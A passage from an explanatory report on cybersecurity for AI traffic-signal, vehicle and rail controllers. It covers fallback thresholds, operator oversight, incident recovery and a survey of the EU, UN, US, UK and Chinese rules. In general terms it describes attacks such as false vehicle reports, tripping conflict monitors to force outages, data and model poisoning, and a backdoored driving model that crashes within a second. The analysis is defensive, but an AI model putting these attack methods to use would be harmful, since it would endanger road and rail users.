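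| Actuated control from loops (invented) | 10 s | 28.4 s | 20% |
| Fixed timing, when an intruder can alter every input | 38.9 s | 56.4 s | 66% |

A better fallback lets the agency act on much weaker evidence. A single alarm is still seldom enough, because only about 3% of a good detector's alarms were correct in the earlier base-rate example. The formula counts only delay and leaves out crashes, so an automated car should switch to its fallback at a far lower probability of compromise than a junction should.

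Any automatic fallback gives attackers another way to disrupt traffic. They can trigger it by sending obviously false data instead of inventing a believable queue. If each alarm imposes 30 minutes of fixed timing, a ten-second burst of false data disrupts the junction for 180 times its own length. Deliberately tripping conflict monitors, the tactic the Michigan researchers described, would cause a longer outage. If this happened at 100 junctions, and four crews each needed 45 minutes to visit and reset a monitor, the last signal would come back after about 19 hours.

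Remote resets are a poor remedy because, although they would shorten the outage, they would also let an intruder clear a genuine fault. It is better to give up as little as possible, since an attacker gains little by triggering a fallback that performs almost as well as the AI controller. The controller can first discard reports from the suspicious sender, then discard all vehicle reports but keep using the road loops, and leave AI control only as a last step. Estimating the missing inputs, as MDRC does, can also delay that last step.

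### When to leave AI control, and when to return

If a junction used the same threshold to leave AI control and return to it, it could switch back and forth every few minutes while the evidence hovered around that value. Two thresholds prevent this. With the cumulative-sum test described earlier, the junction might leave AI control when the sum passes 10 and return only after it has stayed below 2 for 15 minutes. Engineers can choose the upper threshold by replaying old logs to see how often it would have caused a false switch, and by simulating an attacker who stays just below it.

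The waiting time before the junction leaves fallback is harder to choose. With a fixed wait of 15 minutes, an attacker must act four times an hour to keep the junction in fallback. Doubling the wait after every alarm would reduce the switching, but four bursts would then keep the junction in fallback for 225 minutes instead of 60. Making the return depend on removing the cause avoids rewarding the attacker. For example, once the roadside unit has blocked the certificates behind the false reports, there is no reason to wait for hours.

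The conditions for returning the controller to service should also depend on what the agency suspects. After a sensor fault, the controller can return automatically once the sensor's readings again match those of neighbouring sensors. If somebody may have altered the model, the data can look normal while the danger remains, so before the controller returns, an engineer should compare the model file's hash with the approved one and find out how the intruder got in.

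Queues that built up during the fallback may be unlike anything in the policy's training data. Until they clear, the policy can run in shadow mode, where its requests don't change the signals, while engineers watch for strange ones. It can then take over at the end of a normal phase. In a large network, returning a few junctions at a time to the policy's control limits the harm if the diagnosis was wrong.

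### Can a person step in soon enough?

People cannot approve every decision a signal network makes. If each junction makes one decision every ten seconds, a network of 200 makes 20 a second. CISA advises organisations to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, but at a junction a person can realistically approve only the limits, the fallback rules and unusual changes.

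An operator may still have time to stop an attack on signals. The simulated attacks on I-SIG built up slowly enough that an operator would have about 15 minutes after detection to check a camera and switch the junction to another mode, but only if the alarm stood out. At the rate in the base-rate example, operators would see about 32 false alarms for each real one and would learn to ignore them all. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

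How long a driver has to react depends on the attack. The car with the false 80-metre gap took 53 seconds to crash, which is long enough for an attentive driver to notice. The backdoored car in *Stop-and-Go* crashed within about a second. Many alert drivers would need longer than that just to start braking, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Drivers who are only supervising also find it hard to stay alert, because they have nothing to do for hours. The safety operator in the driving seat of the Tempe car was looking at a phone until shortly before the impact.

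A rail dispatcher has time to approve plans from a machine-learning traffic management system, but may not be able to tell when a plausible plan is wrong. Dispatchers who always accept the system's recommendations may gradually lose the ability to judge them, so they need regular practice working without the system.

### Two days without the central system

Some attacks last longer than one shift. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports a SANS finding, cited by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, that only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

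Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that the original question was narrower. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Of those, 15% said yes, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40%, the largest group, did not know. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* gives the same 15% and 40%, and Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, a summary from a sponsor of the survey, confirms the 40%. The coalition's figure is therefore accurate, but it does not mean that the other 85% would fail.

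Security chiefs were far more confident than the practitioners, though fewer of them responded and they were asked a different question. Every chief who answered expected to keep operating through a complete compromise of the office network, 38% indefinitely and 62% temporarily on manual controls. But only 14% reported routine technical testing, so the practitioners' doubts seem better founded.

Earlier surveys look more encouraging, mainly because their questions set a lower standard. In 2023, SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. In a survey of water utilities, it found that 61% had tested manual operation. Neither figure specifies two days, so the 15% is not evidence of a decline.

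These answers come from industry in general and fit some parts of transport better than others. Most signal cabinets can run a stored plan for weeks with no central connection and no staff. Directing traffic by hand at 100 junctions, with two officers at each and three shifts a day, would take 600 people. A rail control centre is more like the plants in the survey, because its staff would have to coordinate trains by telephone and would tire.

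Two days is also a modest target. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) asked organisations that had suffered an incident how long recovery took after containment. It took two days or more for at least 56% of incidents, and more than a month for 19%. These percentages come from only about 73 affected organisations, but the weeks-long outage in Olsztyn is consistent with them.

### Recovering a compromised controller

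An incident plan should let the person on duty bypass the AI without waiting for its supplier. Staff should first keep traffic moving on the local plan. They can then disconnect the suspected network route and copy the running model, its inputs and its logs before anyone restarts the computer, because restarting may erase the only evidence of how the intruder got in.

Restoring a small model file is quick, but finding out what else the intruder changed takes longer. Engineers have to check the cabinet's settings, replace passwords and keys that the intruder could have copied, and confirm that the backup predates the attack. They should also keep traffic data from the incident out of the next training run.

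Christopher found that only about a third of organisations tested or simulated the recovery of their operational technology (OT), and that 16% had never formally tested their resilience plans. Organisations that felt fully prepared were more likely to include field technicians in their exercises, but the size of the difference is unclear because the report gives it as 66% in one place and as a factor of seven in another. Feeling prepared is also weak evidence that an organisation is prepared.

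The 2026 survey suggests a larger practical benefit. Among organisations that had fully built OT into their plans and tested them at least yearly, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents, according to Help Net Security. These are also self-assessments, and well-funded organisations may test more and recover faster. Yet while 83% of exercises required the office IT security team, only 58% required the plant managers, engineers and operators who would have to run the process by hand. A useful exercise for a road agency would include the technicians who hold the cabinet keys and time how long they take to reset a real junction.

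## What do regulators require, and of whom?

Whether an agency has to rehearse a recovery, sign its models or report an attack depends on where it operates and what its AI controls. Some duties come from ordinary laws, which carry fines. In many countries vehicles also need type approval, which means an authority must approve a design before the manufacturer can sell it. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Official guidance is also voluntary, although a buyer can write it into a contract.

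The duties also fall on different organisations. A city or railway is responsible for its own network, and a manufacturer for the products it sells. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" that develops an AI system has more duties than the "deployer" that uses it. A city that buys an AI signal controller is a deployer. If it trains one itself and puts it into service under its own name, it is also a provider.

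### Which AI controllers the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that category. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that come under the EU laws listed in Annex I and need an independent conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include safety components used in managing and operating road traffic.

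The split probably reflects how each kind of equipment reached the market before the Act. No EU authority type-approves a city's signal-timing software, so lawmakers had no existing approval process to add AI requirements to, and they listed the use itself. Cars, trains and aircraft already had approval authorities. The laws governing them are listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to AI systems covered by those laws.

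The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept this division. According to its recitals, the sector laws are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires future aviation rules to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Until the car rules change too, the Act's security article may bind suppliers of traffic lights but not makers of automated cars with respect to their driving models. Annex III also leaves out rail traffic, so a machine-learning system that manages rail traffic would mainly come under rail law.

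A road-traffic system is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Since the Omnibus, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A controller like Nashville's would probably qualify in Europe, because one of its purposes is to slow drivers before they reach a queue.

The Cologne controller is harder to classify. Its purpose is to shorten waits, and the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The conflict monitor prevents the most obvious danger, but a queue reaching back onto a motorway could still cause a fatal crash.

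*EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the draft treats software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. By the same reasoning, a supplier of signal software could not avoid that classification by describing the software's purpose as efficiency.

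However, a recital in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. On a narrow reading, the Act's high-risk rules would not cover software that chooses every green light, because that software is part of how the infrastructure functions. That would be odd, since the Act names road traffic.

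Some listed systems can avoid high-risk status if they do only a narrow or preparatory task. A tool that drafts signal timings for an engineer to approve might qualify, but a control policy that chooses the signal phases itself almost certainly would not. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the provider makes this assessment, records it before launch and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

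### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist unauthorised third parties' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists five AI-specific problems, which the table matches to cases from earlier sections.

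| Term in Article 15 | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data | A detector that hides nine vehicles a cycle from the log |
| Model poisoning | Manipulation of pre-trained components used in training | A public model with a backdoor that a supplier adapts |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | False queue reports at a junction |
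| Confidentiality attacks | Extraction of secrets | Rebuilding a policy from its responses |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model itself | Dangerous acceleration in a rare situation |

Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these problems. For a controller at serious risk of poisoning, filtering the data once before training would therefore not be enough; the provider would also need a way to detect poisoning later and repair the model.

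Article 15's wording fits some attacks better than others. The Cologne controller responded reasonably to the false counts, so a provider could argue that the model made no mistake, but the general duty to resist outside attempts to alter outputs would probably still apply. A driver with valid certificates is authorised to send messages, but not false ones, and Article 15 does not settle whether a driver who sends false messages is an "unauthorised third party". The Act's description of model poisoning does not cover swapping the weights after training, but the general duty clearly does.

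Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses these loops as a cause of data shifts that can occur without an attacker. An attacker can also start one, as the earlier demand-estimator example shows.

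It is unclear whether this rule covers a controller whose weights are fixed in service but which engineers retrain every four weeks. The same feedback loop still exists, because the controller's decisions affect the logged data used to retrain it. A provider that plans regular retraining would be wise to assume the rule applies.

Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. A well-designed fallback mode would therefore help a provider show compliance, but the article does not require one.

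### Dates, old systems and planned changes

The high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems, including those for road traffic, from 2 December 2027, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus delayed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. For cars, trains and aircraft, it will matter more when each sector law adopts its own AI requirements.

A system on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union applies this test to each type and model, so a supplier could sell more units of an unchanged controller in 2029 without complying. However, the original Act requires systems for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. Most customers for signal controllers are public authorities, so few of these systems will stay exempt after that date.

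A system that has already been assessed needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43 exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider decided on them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment.

For a signal controller, the plan might allow monthly retraining with the same inputs, phases and reward, as long as each new version stays within an agreed limit on changed decisions. Retraining within those limits would not need a new assessment, but adding camera data probably would. A poisoned model could also stay within the limits, so the plan should include security conditions, such as signed training data and a second check on suspicious counts.

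For road traffic, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. A "new assessment" therefore means new tests and documents, which an authority may not examine unless something goes wrong.

### The missing cybersecurity standard

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard for AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282.

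The European Union cited late standards as one reason for the new dates. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says many of the standards and guidelines were still being developed after the change took effect. The new dates do not depend on their completion. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan for another extension.

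If the standard is late again, each provider will have to justify its own idea of "appropriate" protection against poisoning, and inspectors will have no agreed test to judge it by.

### Duties for operators and for product makers

Two other EU laws cover ordinary cybersecurity. NIS2, a 2022 directive, applies to operators. It covers rail infrastructure managers, train companies, operators of intelligent transport systems, and road authorities responsible for traffic management, generally if they are at least medium-sized. It excludes public bodies that manage traffic only as a non-essential part of their work, so a small town with six traffic lights may have no duties under it.

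Operators under NIS2 must manage risks to their networks through measures that include incident handling, backups, supply-chain security, access control, training, encryption policies and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one.

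The Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers of products with digital elements, which would include most connected signal controllers and roadside units. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a way to receive security updates. A default password that nobody could change, like the one in Michigan, would be very hard to justify under these rules. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, and must keep a software bill of materials.

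One part of this Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Cars under the EU's vehicle safety regulation and certified aviation products are outside the Act because they have their own rules. Railway equipment has no such general exemption.

The Omnibus repeats a rule linking the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration covers the matching points, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The essential requirements do not mention poisoning, but under a recital in the AI Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A buyer should ask to see that part of the assessment,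 since a manufacturer could issue a declaration based on a very thin assessment.

### What vehicle makers have to show

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval in countries that apply it. The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for finding and handling risks, from design until the vehicles leave service, and certifies it for up to three years. The authority then checks how the manufacturer applied that system to a particular vehicle type.

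An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false V2X messages, false satellite messages and Sybil attacks. Under one of the listed protections, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives. A signature check meets much of this requirement, but it does not show whether the content of a validly signed message is true.

The annex does not list data poisoning or backdoors in learned models. Manufacturers must still assess all relevant risks, so the omission would not excuse them from considering poisoning. The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor for attacks, respond to them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

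UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. Manufacturers must protect updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle has, and work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they need an extension of the approval or a new one before they release the update. Retraining a driving model could easily require this. After a failed wireless update, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or enter a safe state. Neither regulation prescribes a design such as Uptane, but Uptane could help a manufacturer meet both.

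UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads and requires compliance with Nos. 155 and 156. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent forum for adoption in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), have an audited safety management system, and monitor its vehicles after sale. This approach suits learned models better than a fixed list of manoeuvres does, but its effectiveness depends heavily on whether the authority has people who can find the weak points in the argument.

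China has its own binding standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495-2024) and software updates (GB 44496-2024). Both have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and from 2028 they will also apply to types approved earlier. They resemble the UN regulations, but the cybersecurity standard contains more specific technical requirements and test methods. A laboratory can check, for example, whether a car rejects a forged message or an altered update. Writing such a test for a backdoor with an unknown trigger is much harder.

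### The United States

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so there is no equivalent of UN type approval, and federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. One binding Commerce Department rule bans certain connectivity and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban depends on who controls the supplier, so it gives no assurance that software from elsewhere is secure.

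No general federal law sets cybersecurity requirements for traffic signals. The most relevant guidance is the joint principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. Their description of operational technology includes systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic. According to the disclaimer, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary."

The document has four principles. The first is that operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff. The second is that they should decide whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do the job. The third covers governance: named responsibilities, audits, and tests before live use. The fourth covers human oversight, monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms.

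The advice on buying is the easiest part to make binding. CISA and its partners recommend contracts that require vendors to explain where AI is embedded in a product, provide a software bill of materials and disclose signs that the AI can take improper actions. A road agency could also require that the product work without a permanent connection to the vendor's cloud and that agency staff can turn off the AI features. CISA and its partners also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions in OT.

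Some of the security companies that contributed to the document sell the kind of monitoring it recommends. Most of the advice would cost a vendor little to follow, though, and the disclosure clauses mainly benefit buyers.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has regulated cybersecurity at the larger railways since the end of 2021 through binding security directives, which expire unless it renews them. These railways must have a cybersecurity coordinator and an incident response plan, and must report incidents to CISA within 24 hours. A further directive from 2022 requires designated railways to separate OT from office networks, control access, monitor continuously and install security patches according to risk. Each railway proposes its own measures in a plan that TSA must approve.

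In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would cover about 70 freight railways and 35 passenger and transit operators. Until it finalises such a rule, the duties come from directives that could lapse. Neither the directives nor the proposal sets detailed requirements for machine-learning models, so a railway has to treat a poisoned model as another risk to its operational technology.

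### The British code and the railway standard

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is also voluntary. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and divide the work among developers, operators and the people who control the data. Developers should document where training data came from, publish hashes of model components they share, and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. Operators should log the system's behaviour and look for sudden or gradual changes.

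The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. CISA lists the specification among the top technical standards for AI security, but it also warns that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance. The standard would still give a road agency a ready-made list of questions for suppliers.

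IEC 63452 covers railway cybersecurity and builds on a European specification, TS 50701, which adapts the IEC 62443 series of industrial security standards to rail. Engineers divide the railway into zones with similar security needs, identify every connection between them, and choose a security level for each zone. The lowest level protects against accidental misuse and the highest against attackers with extensive resources.

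For example, an engineer might put a learned traffic manager in one zone and the interlocking in another, and allow only route requests to pass between them. The standard would help stop an intruder in the first zone from reaching the second. It does not deal specifically with false data that arrive over an approved connection and corrupt the model. Until the final edition is available, railways can refer to TS 50701 in contracts.

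### Are the rules good enough?

Critics can object that an inspector could test little of Article 15. It gives no way to tell whether a controller as easy to mislead as the one in Cologne is "appropriately" secure. It requires the Commission to encourage ways to measure accuracy and robustness, but that requirement does not explicitly mention cybersecurity.

It is reasonable to leave the detail to standards, which experts can revise more easily than laws, because attacks change quickly and a limit suitable for a quiet junction might be useless beside a motorway. But this only works if the standards exist. Until they do, a buyer can put its own test in a contract, for example that with ten false vehicles per lane the mean wait must stay below that of a properly tuned fixed plan.

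William Fry calls the justification for the postponement defensible, because standards and competent assessors were not ready, but says it sends companies a mixed signal. The duties hardly changed, and a company that begins in 2027 may not finish in time. The delay also lets suppliers install learned controllers for another year or more without a binding European rule that names data poisoning.

A second complaint is that several laws require separate reports on the same attack. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday an intruder exploits a flaw in a signal controller, stops a European city's traffic system and copies drivers' travel records. Suppose also that everyone involved learns of the attack immediately.

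| Who reports | Law | First report due | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | NIS2 | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m., then a final report within a month |
| The controller's manufacturer | Cyber Resilience Act | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m., then a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| The city, for the travel records | Data protection law | Thursday, 9 a.m. | As more facts emerge |
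| The AI provider, once the high-risk rules apply | AI Act | Wednesday, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | When the investigation is complete |

The staff who write these reports may also be trying to restart the signals, but the reports serve different purposes. The city's report helps the authorities judge the disruption, while the manufacturer's lets them warn other cities with the same controller. A shared form and one website would remove most of the duplication and still serve both purposes. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for several of these reports in a broader package, but White & Case notes that the package's changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

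Under-reporting may be a bigger problem for AI controllers. A false-data attack that causes only delay may not count as an "irreversible" disruption under the AI Act, because traffic jams clear, and it might not be significant enough for NIS2 either. An attacker could add a few imaginary vehicles every morning for months without anyone having a duty to report it, even if an engineer noticed. Voluntary sharing between road agencies would help, because a pattern that one city mistakes for bad tuning may look suspicious when five cities report it.

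The division between sector laws leaves similar gaps. European law names poisoning for road-traffic systems but not yet in the main cybersecurity rules for cars. A manufacturer's duty to manage all risks formally includes poisoning already, and sector regulators can argue that they know their equipment better than a general AI authority would. But whether the duty works in practice depends on what auditors ask for, and an auditor who follows the list in Regulation No. 155 would find no entry for poisoning.

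The final table compares the regimes. "General" means that a broad security duty covers the subject without naming it.

| Regime | Binding? Who must comply? | Authentication | Encryption | Poisoning | Update control | Monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk road-traffic systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027; providers, with fewer duties for deployers | General | General | Named | New assessment after an unplanned substantial change | Logs and checks in service | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
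| NIS2 | Yes, through national law; larger transport operators | Multi-factor, where appropriate | Policies required | General | Secure maintenance | General | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, fully from 11 December 2027; manufacturers | Required | Required where relevant | General | Security updates for a support period | Security logs | 24 and 72 hours, since September 2026 |
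| UN Nos. 155 and 156 | Yes, where countries apply them; vehicle makers | Of messages and updates | Protection of keys and data | General | Detailed, with new approval if needed | Of attacks on vehicles | At least yearly, to the approval authority |
| China's GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Yes; vehicle makers | Tested | Tested | General | Detailed | Required | Mainly under other laws |
| TSA rail directives | Yes, while in force; designated railways | Access control | For OT data that cross office networks | General | Patches according to risk | Continuous | To CISA within 24 hours |
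| Joint principles of December 2025 | No; OT owners and operators | Recommended | Recommended | Named | Tests before live use | Inputs, outputs and drift | Voluntary sharing |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No; developers, operators and data custodians | Access control | General | Named | New tests after major updates | Logs and changes in behaviour | Plans and notice to users |
| IEC 63452 | Only through a law or contract; railways and suppliers | By security level | By security level | General | Patch management | Detection and response | Left to national law |
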